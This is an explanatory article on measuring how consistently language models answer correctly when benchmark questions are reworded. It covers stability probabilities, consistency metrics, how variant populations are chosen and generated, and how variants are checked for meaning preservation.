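# Measuring whether a language model's answer survives rewording: valid variants and how many are needed

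## What answer stability means for a single question

Answer stability is how consistently a language model answers a question correctly when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Evaluators usually test language models on benchmarks, fixed collections of questions with known answers, and ask each question once, in its author's wording. In a stability test, they ask the same question in many wordings and estimate how often the model answers correctly.

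Take a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, in five wordings, with invented answers from an imaginary model:

| Wording | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| In which city was Marie Curie born? | Warsaw | yes |
| What was Marie Curie's city of birth? | Warsaw | yes |
| Which city was the birthplace of Marie Curie? | Paris | no |
| Marie Curie was born in what city? | Warsaw | yes |
| Name the city where Marie Curie was born. | Paris | no |

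An evaluator who happened to use the top wording would record a correct answer. This is weak evidence of stability, because a model that is right on only half the wordings would produce the same result half the time. Strictly, one correct answer rules out only a model that fails on every wording.

Real tests use rewordings as ordinary as these. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) pairs "What is the place of birth for" a person with "Where was" that person "born?". *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure on a question whose correct answer is "Greek". Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered the original wording correctly but gave "film" for one rewording and "English" for another.

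### The stability probability

An *item* is one benchmark question and its correct answer. A *variant* is a reworded or otherwise altered version of an item that should have the same correct answer. A *perturbation set* is all the variants of one item that the evaluator uses in a test. The five rows above form one perturbation set.

Those five sentences matter only because they represent a *variant population*, the full range of possible wordings with the probability of each. The population might be every way that users of a chatbot would type the question, weighted by how often they would type it, or every way that the benchmark's author could have written it. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) use the second kind in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* They built ParaNLU, a dataset of human-written paraphrases, to estimate how likely it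 is that a model would have received the same credit had someone written the test question differently.

The *stability probability*, θ, is the chance that the model answers an item correctly on a variant drawn at random from the variant population. If p(v) is the probability of variant v and c(v) is the chance that the model answers v correctly, then

θ = Σ p(v) · c(v), summed over all variants v in the population.

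When the model runs deterministically, always choosing its most probable next word, each c(v) is either 0 or 1, and θ is the share of the population on which the model is right. When the model samples its words at random, c(v) can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and θ also includes *decoding noise*, the variation in answers when the same text is entered again. Yu and colleagues switched sampling off in the model under test so that they could attribute a changed answer to the changed wording.

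θ therefore belongs to a model, an item and a population together. A model might have θ = 0.95 on an item when the population is edited English and 0.7 on the same item when the population is hurried typing on a phone, and neither number would be wrong. A published stability figure with no stated population is hard to interpret.

Evaluators estimate θ, which they never observe directly, as k/n, where k is the number of the n variants the model got right. For the table above, the estimate is 3/5, or 0.6.

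### Staying correct and staying the same

If the imaginary model had said "Paris" all five times, its answer would have been perfectly stable, but θ would be 0. The literature on rewording measures two different properties, whether an answer stays the same and whether it stays correct, sometimes under the single name "consistency".

Stability is easier to measure than correctness because it needs no answer key. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a typical result. Across six wordings of each four-option question, models on average chose the same option every time for about 70–85% of questions. Those percentages don't show how many of the consistent answers were correct.

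Stable answers are often wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of clinical question answering, Gemma 2 had the highest consistency of the models tested and the lowest accuracy. On 77 of 200 medical exam questions, it picked the same wrong option under all five prompt styles.

Larger models also give stable wrong answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, altering each question in up to ten ways with three variants per way. By their definition, 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those cases every variant got the same wrong answer. One of the ten alterations negates the question, which changes the correct answer, but for plain paraphrases the share was still 68.5%.

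Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that they are correct. In the same data, the odds of error were about eight times higher where the answers disagreed. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how far a model's answers shifted. On arithmetic word problems, a randomly chosen correct answer was steadier than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. On high-school statistics questions the figure was about 60%, where chance would give 50%, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model stays correct still needs the answer key.

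### Four measures over a whole benchmark

θ describes one item. A benchmark has hundreds or thousands, and there are several ways to boil their θ values down to one number.

*Average accuracy* is the mean of θ over items, written E[θ]. *Strict accuracy* is the share of items that the model answers correctly on every tested variant, which is what papers usually mean by robust accuracy. *Correct-on-at-least-one accuracy* is the share that it answers correctly on at least one tested variant. *Paraphrastic consistency*, from Srikanth and colleagues, is the chance that the model gets two random variants of the same item both right or both wrong.

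*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The model's average accuracy was 37.4%, its strict accuracy was 25.0%, and it answered 49.2% of questions correctly on at least one variant. Subtracting strict accuracy from at-least-one accuracy gives the share of questions it answered correctly on some variants but not all, about 24%.

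Strict and at-least-one accuracy both depend on how many variants the evaluator tries. If the evaluator draws n variants independently, an item passes the strict test with probability θⁿ and the at-least-one test with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. For the same model, an item with θ = 0.9 passes the strict test 59% of the time with five variants and 35% of the time with ten. A strict accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its n, and strict accuracies from tests with different numbers of variants are not directly comparable.

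Lucky guesses can also inflate at-least-one accuracy. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random, independently for each of five variants, would score about 76%, so the score is a poor ceiling on what the model knows. It is a fair ceiling for free-form answers, where a lucky guess is rare.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on paraphrased questions, then tested it on up to eight rewordings per question from the SimpleQuestions benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 26.4% and strict accuracy from 6.1% to 16.9%, while at-least-one accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The share of questions the model got right on some rewordings and wrong on others fell from about 32% to about 19%. Training most likely moved many of these questions to always right and a smaller number to always wrong. Average accuracy alone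 would have shown a modest gain but not this shift.

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when individual answers change. Tran (2026) swapped easily confused words in multiple-choice science questions in *perturber*, a paper on a tool for making such edits. Around fifty answers changed on each model, but the net change in accuracy was close to zero because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

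### Deriving consistency from θ

Paraphrastic consistency has a simple formula in terms of θ. Fix one item and draw two variants independently from its population. The model gets both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Adding these gives

θ² + (1 − θ)² = 1 − 2θ(1 − θ).

The subtracted term is the chance of a split result: right then wrong, or wrong then right, each with probability θ(1 − θ). Averaging over items gives

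consistency = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

An item contributes 1 when θ is 0 or 1 and only 0.5 when θ is 0.5. (With few variants per item, putting the observed shares k/n straight into this formula makes consistency look higher than it is.)

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that comes up "yes" with probability θ, which ties consistency to a split of the total variance. Let R be 1 if the model answers a randomly chosen variant of a randomly chosen item correctly and 0 if it does not. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, says that

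Var(R) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The term E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance *within* items. Because the item stays fixed, this variance comes from wording, plus decoding noise if the model samples. Var(θ) is the variance *between* items, which arises because some questions are harder for the model than others, however they are phrased. Srikanth and colleagues divide the within-item variance by the total to get the proportion of variance attributable to paraphrasing, which runs from 0, where wording makes no difference, to 1, where wording accounts for all the variance.

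Average accuracy, A, alone determines the total variance, Var(R) = A(1 − A). The within-item part cannot exceed this total, so consistency cannot fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A). That minimum is 0.5 for a model with 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. Consistency therefore has to be interpreted alongside accuracy, since a consistency of 0.91 would be impressive for the 50% model but close to the worst possible result for the 95% model.

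### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models both have 80% average accuracy. Model A has θ = 0.8 on every item, while Model B has θ = 1 on 80% of the items and θ = 0 on the rest. A standard benchmark, with one wording per item, would score both at about 80% and so could not distinguish them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance within items (wording) | 0.16 | 0 |
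| Variance between items | 0 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrastic consistency | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Strict accuracy, five variants | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Correct on at least one of five | >0.99 | 0.80 |

Model A's consistency is 1 − 2(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.68, the lowest possible for its accuracy. For Model B, every θ(1 − θ) is zero, so its consistency is 1.

Model A can answer every item but loses a fifth of its marks because of how the questions are phrased, so any single answer from it could be wrong. Asking it each question in five independently drawn wordings and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to at least 94%. This would not help Model B, which fails the same items in every wording. A user who knew which items those were could rely on Model B completely for the others.

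Real models tend to fall between these extremes. A model with θ = 1 on 60% of items and θ = 0.5 on the remaining 40% also averages 80% accuracy. Its consistency is 0.8, and wording accounts for 62.5% of its variance.

Model B's perfect score hides something too. Consistency credits it for the items that it always gets wrong, and by the same rule a model with θ = 0 everywhere would score 1. On questions with more than two possible answers, the wrong answers need not even match: "film" and "English" count as consistent with each other, since both are wrong. One repair is to count only the pairs in which both answers are correct. *SecJev* (2026), a study of decision models for security work, uses a both-correct score for this purpose. In terms of θ it is E[θ²], and it follows from the other two measures:

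both correct = average accuracy − (1 − consistency)/2.

That gives 0.64 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B. Dividing by average accuracy gives the chance that a model that answers one wording correctly also answers another correctly, which is 0.8 for Model A and 1 for Model B. This is perhaps the closest single measure of what a benchmark reader wants to know, which is whether the model would still have been right if someone had asked differently.

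### How an estimate of θ goes wrong

All of these measures depend on estimates of θ, and the estimate of 0.6 for the Marie Curie item could be inaccurate for any of three reasons.

The variants may be faulty. If one of the five had read "Which city was Marie Curie's home?", "Paris" would have been a reasonable answer, and marking it wrong would count the evaluator's mistake as the model's. Faulty variants can also make a model look better than it is, for instance when a rewording gives the answer away.

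Five wordings may be too few. A model with θ = 0.8 gets all five right about a third of the time, so a perfect score does not establish that the answer is stable.

The evaluator may also misscore the answers. If a model replies "Warszawa", the city's Polish name, it is correct, but a program that looks for the string "Warsaw" will mark it wrong. If the model uses the Polish name more often with some wordings than with others, this scoring error will look like sensitivity to wording.

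Adding more variants reduces only the error that comes from having too few. If the method that writes the variants produces one faulty wording in ten, that proportion will stay the same at five hundred variants, and the estimate will become more precise but converge on the wrong value.

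## Choosing which rewordings count and how to produce them

The Marie Curie item has no θ until the evaluator decides which wordings count and how much weight each one gets. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that its five wordings are the whole population. The imaginary model was right on "In which city was Marie Curie born?" and two others, and wrong on "Name the city where Marie Curie was born" and one other. The same five answers give very different values of θ:

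| What the variants represent | Weights | θ |
|---|---|---|
| All five wordings equally | 20% each | 0.6 |
| Users who mostly type "In which city was Marie Curie born?" | 60% for that wording, 10% for each of the rest | 0.8 |
| Users who mostly type "Name the city where Marie Curie was born" | 60% for that wording, 10% for each of the rest | 0.3 |
| An adversary who picks the wording | 100% on a wording the model fails | 0 |

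The right population of rewordings depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on measuring the effect of one targeted edit to a prompt, compares choosing a set of harmless rewordings to choosing the control condition in an experiment.

### Four candidate populations

For a deployed product, the natural population is the wordings that real users would type, since θ then predicts how often users get the right answer. Privacy limits access to user data, so most evaluators have to approximate it (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Say It Another Way*). One approach is to give people a need instead of a sentence to reword. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) uses UQV100, a collection for which 263 crowd workers read short backstories and typed the search query they would use, with no existing query to copy.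 One backstory describes a friend who is worried about their health after visiting the UK during the mad cow outbreak.

A second candidate population, used by Srikanth and colleagues, is every wording the question's author might have chosen. It suits claims about a benchmark score. It is narrower than the first population because benchmark authors write careful, edited English.

In practice, evaluators most often ask a language model for paraphrases and test on those that pass some filters. This population of rewordings is easy to reproduce, but it is interesting only as a stand-in for some other population. Faghih and colleagues, who generated their variants with GPT-4.1-mini, call the result a conservative lower bound on real-world variation. That is plausible for slang and typos, which their variants mostly lack. But they also discarded any variant that shared 80% or more of its words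 with the original. Real users produce many such near-copies, and a model will probably answer most of them alike, so this filter could make models look less stable than users would find them.

The last candidate is the worst case. Yu and colleagues trained a paraphrase generator to find wordings that cause factual errors, and counted a failure only if another model judged that the wording kept the meaning. This suits security work, where someone may be looking for such wordings on purpose. But if the model is deterministic, an exhaustive search will find a failure for every item with θ below 1, so an item with θ = 0.999 scores the same as one with θ = 0.2. Real searches are not exhaustive, so the score also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched. The search will also tend to find wordings that pass the meaning check despite changing the meaning.

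*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier work in which even strong models' performance dropped substantially on their worst prompts, which were often hard to predict.

### Are all wordings equally likely?

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that all meaning-preserving variants of a prompt are equally likely, on the grounds that they mean the same thing. Many evaluators make the same assumption without stating it.

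Wordings with the same meaning aren't necessarily equally common. "In what municipality did Marie Curie's birth take place?" is a valid paraphrase, but hardly anyone would type it. The UQV100 workers wrote 10,835 queries, but only 5,744 were distinct after normalisation, so almost half repeated another query. If people chose independently from a huge set of equally likely wordings, they would almost never repeat each other. People clearly favour some phrasings over others, though full questions would repeat less often than short search queries do.

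It is also mathematically impossible to make all English sentences equally likely, because sentences have no maximum length and there are therefore infinitely many of them. In practice, evaluators give equal weight to each variant on a finite list, so the weight each wording gets depends on how they drew up the list. If 30 of 40 variants are near-copies of one sentence, those near-copies together get 75% of the weight.

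Equal weights are still a sensible convention for arbitrary choices, such as spacing, the order of answer options, or whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers. A question with four options has 24 possible orders, and there is rarely a reason to favour any of them. For the wording of the question itself, weights based on usage data are better where such data exists. Lior and colleagues allow for other distributions, and with usage weights the estimate becomes Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ instead of k/n, where wᵢ is the usage weight of wording i and cᵢ is the model's result on it (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

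### Kinds of change

Rewording the question is the most familiar change. Tran's tool does this with separate settings for swapping vocabulary, restructuring grammar, shifting register (formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike) and writing in the voice of an invented persona. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests 23 models on two separate sets of variants, one that replaces words with synonyms and one that changes the grammatical structure but keeps the words.

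Separating types of paraphrase is useful because their effects can cancel. Chataigner and colleagues tested nine small models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and BBQ, a test of social bias. On BBQ, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.12% relative to the original wording, averaged over five types of paraphrase. But formal rewriting raised it by 1.92%, and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

Chataigner and colleagues report larger effects for single subjects, but these results are less trustworthy. Gemma3-12B's accuracy in abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when they switched sentences between active and passive voice, but MMLU has only 100 test questions on that subject. Worse, when they checked their automatic filter against human annotators on BBQ sentences, only 43% of the voice changes it accepted were valid, so faulty variants could easily explain the fall.

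Changing the *instruction*, the text that tells the model what to do with each question, affects every item at once. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with instructions reworded in many ways. In some cases, a model ranked first under one instruction and last under an equivalent one. For ten simple word tasks, agreement between the rankings from different instructions ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to rewording.

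Evaluators can also shuffle the answer options without changing any words, or add typos. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) includes typos and irregular spacing as one of five rewriting styles, all produced by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tran's tool can also make typos by fixed rules, and Tran cautions that rule-based and model-generated noise may degrade models differently.

Finally, many benchmark prompts include solved example questions, called *shots*, before the real one. An evaluator can vary how many shots to include, which ones to use and how to present them.

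### What to average and what to report separately

Readers want an average over some of these factors, but others change what the test measures. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a rule for telling them apart. A factor is a *replicate*, and evaluators average over it, if its settings are interchangeable and the description of the reported result doesn't specify one. It is a *protocol*, and evaluators report each setting separately, if the description does specify the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy". Evaluators classify each factor before the analysis and treat doubtful cases as protocols.

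Li and Ni's main example uses 2,365 four-option science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. They scored each model under 16 configurations, made from four instruction wordings and four option orders, first with no worked examples and then with two. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples but trailed it by 16.6 with two. Averaging over both settings would give Qwen2-1.5B a lead of 6.4 points and hide the reversal. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. When in doubt, they prefer to keep settings separate, because separating two that in fact agree loses only some statistical power.

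The example also shows a gap in the rule. Llama-3.2-3B's two-shot drop on ARC disappears when the two solved questions are given as earlier chat turns instead of as text in the same message. The term "two-shot accuracy" doesn't specify the format, so a careless evaluator might average over both formats. The requirement that settings be interchangeable should prevent this, but only if the evaluator suspects that the format matters.

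Li and Ni themselves classify wording, option order and the number of worked examples. The other rows of this table extend their rule:

| Kind of change | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | "Which city was she born in?" for "What was her city of birth?" | Average |
| Instruction wording | "Pick one option" for "Choose the best answer" | Average, unless the product will use one fixed instruction |
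| Option order | "Warsaw" as option A or option C | Average |
| Typos | "Marie Cuire" | Report separately, by error rate |
| Dialect or register | African American English, legal English | Report separately if the claim concerns particular users |
| Number of worked examples | None or two | Report separately |

Instructions are an exception because a company that builds a product writes the instruction once and can choose the best one it finds. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that such developers compare models on each model's best instruction, while people who build the models look at performance across many instructions. The company still can't choose how its users word their questions.

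### Ways of producing variants

Human writers bring their own vocabulary and habits, but they are slow and expensive, and they may stay close to the original sentence. To encourage variety, Srikanth and colleagues showed workers, as they typed, how much their wording overlapped with the original.

*Templates* are sentences with a slot, such as "In which city was [person] born?". Once someone has checked a template's meaning, the evaluator can fill the slot with thousands of names. The evaluator also knows the exact probability of each wording, which no other method offers. Templates suit benchmarks with many questions of the same form. They are little use for arithmetic word problems that each tell a different story, and a flaw in one template affects every item that uses it.

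*Round-trip translation* translates a question into another language and back. The result depends on the intermediate language, and errors build up over repeated trips. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that repeated translation and repeated paraphrasing both cause such distortion. Each variant should therefore be made from the original question, not from the previous variant.

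Most recent studies use an LLM to do the rewording. Mizrahi and colleagues compared three ways of having GPT-3.5 Turbo write new instructions: rephrasing directly, describing the task before writing instructions for it, and splitting that process over three calls. A human checker accepted 90% of the instructions for one benchmark and 84% for another. Describing the task first had the highest acceptance rate on one benchmark (96%) and the lowest on the other (81%), so a method that works well on one benchmark may not on another.

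Explicit rules don't guarantee valid output either. Chataigner and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a definition and examples for each type of paraphrase. Human annotators accepted only 33% of GPT-4o's switches between active and passive voice and 39% of DeepSeek's. Of DeepSeek's synonym substitutions, 62% were valid, but it wrote several per sentence, so 98% of sentences got at least one valid version.

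### One call for five versions, or five calls for one

An evaluator who wants five variants from an LLM can request them as a list or make a separate request for each one. Lists are popular because they encourage variety. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), a study of bias in several languages, uses them for this reason.

The versions in a list are not independent draws. A language model writes from left to right, and each version depends on those before it. If the versions are v₁ to v₅, the probability of the list is

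P(v₁) · P(v₂ | v₁) · P(v₃ | v₁, v₂) · … · P(v₅ | v₁, …, v₄),

whereas five independent draws would have probability P(v₁) · P(v₂) · … · P(v₅). Once the model has written the obvious rewording, it will usually try something else. Position matters too. Chataigner and colleagues requested up to five versions in descending order of preference and found the quality inconsistent across them. They then kept the first version that passed their filters, which tilts the test towards the generator's favourite wordings.

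The share of correct answers on a full list is still an unbiased estimate of θ, provided that the population is "a random version from a random list". But the usual standard error for n independent draws, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), will be too large if the versions in a list cover different phrasings, and too small if they share a quirk, such as the same added word. Separate calls are independent, so ten calls for five versions each give ten independent lists, and the spread of the ten list averages shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

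Separate calls avoid this dependence if the generator samples its words at random. Without random sampling, identical requests should all return the same text. Even with it, separate calls produce repeats. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) found more varied vocabulary when the model could see its earlier responses than when it produced them independently. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) collected 500 outputs in three ways, with one, five or ten per call. As the outputs accumulated, the single-output calls became less and less likely to produce anything new.

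Duplicate rewordings should sometimes be kept. If the population is what the generator produces, a wording that appears in three of five samples should count three times, and deleting the duplicates shifts the estimate towards weighting each distinct wording equally.

Rewordings sampled independently from a generator are still not a sample of what users write. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that chat-style models, asked repeatedly for one answer at a time, fail to reproduce distributions that they can describe well in a single call. On survey opinions, one request for the whole distribution was about 2.1 times as accurate as combining answers from simulated people. If phrasing works the same way, an evaluator should ask a model how common each style of question is, then use a random-number generator to pick styles in those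 proportions. This extrapolates from opinions to wordings, but it would be easy to try.

*Mind the Language Gap* found that asking for a list of two, five or ten paraphrases made little difference to how similar they were to the source sentence. This comparison does not show how much the paraphrases differ from one another, so a list of ten could contain distinct wordings or near-copies.

### Human and machine variants compared

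Srikanth and colleagues compared human-written and machine-generated variants of 1,000 reasoning problems in ParaNLU. In some problems, the model chooses which of two explanations better fits a short story (α-NLI). In the rest, it decides whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely (three datasets whose names begin with δ). Crowd workers wrote 7,782 valid variants, and a dedicated paraphrasing model and an early version of GPT-3 generated another 7,295.

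One of the paper's authors checked every variant. Four validators judged a sample of 100 human-written variants and agreed well on which were acceptable (Fleiss's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The human variants were further from the original sentences in both vocabulary and grammar, and less similar in meaning:

| Dataset | Vocabulary distance: machine / human | Grammar distance: machine / human | Similarity of meaning: machine / human |
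|---|---|---|---|
| α-NLI | 25.0 / 35.3 | 20.3 / 26.8 | 74.3 / 64.0 |
| δ-SNLI | 24.1 / 34.4 | 18.5 / 24.6 | 76.3 / 67.4 |
| δ-ATOMIC | 30.4 / 36.9 | 19.2 / 22.4 | 66.7 / 58.7 |
| δ-SOCIAL | 30.8 / 40.0 | 22.2 / 24.5 | 70.1 / 60.1 |

Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on these tasks and found that it was more consistent on the machine-generated variants in three of the four datasets. They suggest that generators tend to use common phrases, which are also easier for the model being tested. For example, a generator is unlikely to turn "the man spraying the car" into "servicemen sprinkling the automobile".

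The study shows that these machine variants were easier, but two features of its design leave it unclear whether machine authorship was the reason. First, the crowd workers saw the whole problem, while the generators saw only the sentence to reword. The exception among the four datasets was δ-SOCIAL, whose problems have no opening premise and so give a human writer less context to draw on. Second, the rules let writers add small details, so that "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon", and such additions may account for some of the extra difficulty of the human variants.

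The finding about diversity holds less well for newer generators. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) found that ChatGPT's paraphrases had more varied vocabulary and grammar than crowd workers'. This result and ParaNLU's can both be right, because the 2023 study measured vocabulary size and the differences between paraphrases, while ParaNLU's table measures distance from the original. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, Zendel and colleagues found more varied syntax in LLM-written web search queries than in human ones, but still concluded that LLMs could not yet replace human searchers because the LLM queries led to different evaluation results. For text in general, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that humans still write with greater variety and more complex structures.

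The evidence that generators tend to produce typical, tidy wording has held up better. Chataigner and colleagues classified unguided LLM paraphrases and found mostly formal rewriting and synonyms, though they warn that their classifier makes many false matches. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) found purely LLM-written search queries too specific and too formal. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found LLM-written passages slightly more predictable to a language model than human-written ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A generator can therefore score higher than crowd workers on diversity and still never produce a terse, ungrammatical question such as "curie born where".

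Showing the generator human-written examples helps. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, a system looked up similar human queries before writing its own, and blinded judges mostly rated its queries as equal to human ones. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), the LLM instead writes queries for different user profiles.

None of these studies repeats ParaNLU's central measurement, a model's consistency on human and machine variants of the same items. Machine variants probably still make models look a little better than human variants do. The effect on average accuracy may be small, since Chataigner and colleagues got similar overall scores from unguided paraphrases and from paraphrases designed to imitate users.

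### When the tested model writes its own variants

Generators can also add concepts that the person asking would not know. Ma and colleagues compared 77,004 LLM-written search queries with human queries for the same information needs. For a need about mad cow disease, a person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while an LLM's query mentioned prion disease and Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms that a searcher would learn only from the results. Such terms made up 7.4% of the specific concepts in the LLM queries. People who checked a sample confirmed only about two-thirds of the flagged terms, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%. An explicit instruction to avoid unsupported concepts did not eliminate them.

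This matters most when the model under test also generates the rewordings. A model that would answer that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw may write "In which Polish city was Marie Curie born?", which hints at the right answer, while a model that would answer Paris may ask for the French city, which hints at the wrong one. In both cases the model's answers will look more consistent than they are. The rewordings will also be in the model's own usual style of English.

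Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the variants and check their meaning, and also tested it. Their data allow a rough comparison with two related models. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model's answers received at least two different grades:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini (wrote the variants) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 18.0 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
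| TruthfulQA | 25.3 | 21.0 | 28.3 |
| GSM8K | 15.9 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| MATH-500 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-4.1-mini looks much steadier on SimpleQA but shows no clear advantage over GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. The SimpleQA result also has other possible explanations. GPT-4.1-mini got 15.7% of the original questions right, against 38.3% for GPT-4.1, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. GPT-4o's accuracy was also low, at 19.8%, but it declined to answer about half the questions, and switching between answering and declining counts as a change of grade.

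A proper test would have two models, A and B, each write variants of the same items and then answer both sets. Write θ(A, B) for model A's average accuracy on B's variants. The advantage of writing one's own is then

[θ(A, A) − θ(A, B)] − [θ(B, A) − θ(B, B)].

The subtraction removes any general difference in difficulty between the two sets and in ability between the two models. A positive result means the models do better on their own wordings. Chataigner and colleagues took the simpler precaution of not testing either of their generators. An evaluator who has to test the generator can at least add a second generator from another developer and report the results on its variants separately.

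## Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning and the correct answer

Every method of producing variants lets through some that ask a different question. Bentham and Srikumar (2026), in *InfiniteScienceGym*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark tests models on simulated research projects: folders of data files, with questions that a program can answer exactly. The program writes the questions in a stiff template style, and three language models reworded them to sound like a researcher's. Bentham and Srikumar then read 50 rewordings by each model:

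| Model that did the rewording | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |

Gemma changed the meaning of 19 questions, and at least 17 of those rewordings were fluent, so fluency doesn't show that a variant is valid.

### Three standards of equivalence

Whether a variant is faulty depends on how much of the original it has to preserve. The table judges four rewordings of "In which city was Marie Curie born?" by three standards, from loosest to strictest:

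| Rewording | Same correct answer | Same problem in context | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city did Marie Curie run her laboratory? | no | no | no |
| What is the capital of Poland? | yes | no | no |
| In which Polish city was Marie Curie born? | yes | yes | no |
| What was Marie Curie's city of birth? | yes | yes | yes |

A rewording must keep the same correct answer, but that alone doesn't show that it keeps the meaning. "What is the capital of Poland?" and "In which city was Marie Curie born?" both have the answer Warsaw, but a model that knows only the first fact would look sensitive to wording when it actually lacks the second. Different questions can also have the same answer by accident. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed one number in each of a set of school maths problems, aiming to change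 the answer. When they checked the edited problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 10% still had the original answer. This can happen when an answer is rounded up, since 30 eggs and 31 eggs both need three boxes of 12.

The middle standard comes from the ParaNLU dataset. Srikanth and colleagues call a paraphrase *label-preserving* if it has the same correct answer, contradicts nothing in the surrounding context and stays consistent with the situation the original describes. In one example, the model has to judge whether a man at a grocery checkout is smiling. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount" because both facts make a smile more likely. The two sentences still differ in meaning, since not every discount comes from a coupon.

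Two questions are fully equivalent if they would have the same correct answers whatever the facts were. "In which Polish city was Marie Curie born?" is not fully equivalent to asking where she was born, because if she had been born in Paris, only the second question would have an answer. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, apply the same idea to instructions for robot arms. They count a rewording as equivalent only if a competent robot would have to do exactly the same thing in every situation.

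Testing a variant against hypothetical facts finds variants that keep the right answer only by luck. One template in InfiniteScienceGym asks about experiments where the pH was 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0, while Gemma's version asks about an acidity from 4.0 to 6.0. The answer is the same if the files contain no other values in that range, but it probably changes if some experiments ran at 4.5.

Full equivalence is the right standard when the evaluator wants to attribute a changed answer to wording alone. The label-preserving standard suits an evaluator whose variants represent any question the author might have written, which could easily have involved a coupon. A published share of valid variants is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which standard the readers applied.

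### Rules, similarity scores and entailment

The easiest check is a rule that a program can apply, such as requiring every number and formula in the original to appear in the variant. Liu and colleagues required this of their paraphrases of maths problems. The rule would catch Gemma's rewording of the pH question, which dropped the 5.0. If a string must not change at all, it is better to protect it before rewording than to check it afterwards. Bentham and Srikumar replaced each file path with a placeholder before rewording and restored the path afterwards, so the model could not miscopy it.

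A rewording can keep a number but change the condition around it. Another InfiniteScienceGym template is about cases where an oscillator's oscillations die out in at most 269.3 seconds. Qwen3 4B changed this to cases where they "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which is the opposite. A rule that the number must appear in the rewording would accept this version. The same rule, applied to exact digits, would reject GPT-OSS's correct version because it writes a setting of 0.0 as "zero". Converting number words to digits first would fix that problem, but checking numbers can't detect a reversed condition.

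*Embedding similarity* compares the sentences as wholes. An embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, a vector, and places sentences on similar subjects close together. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. Evaluators set a floor and discard any variant that falls below it.

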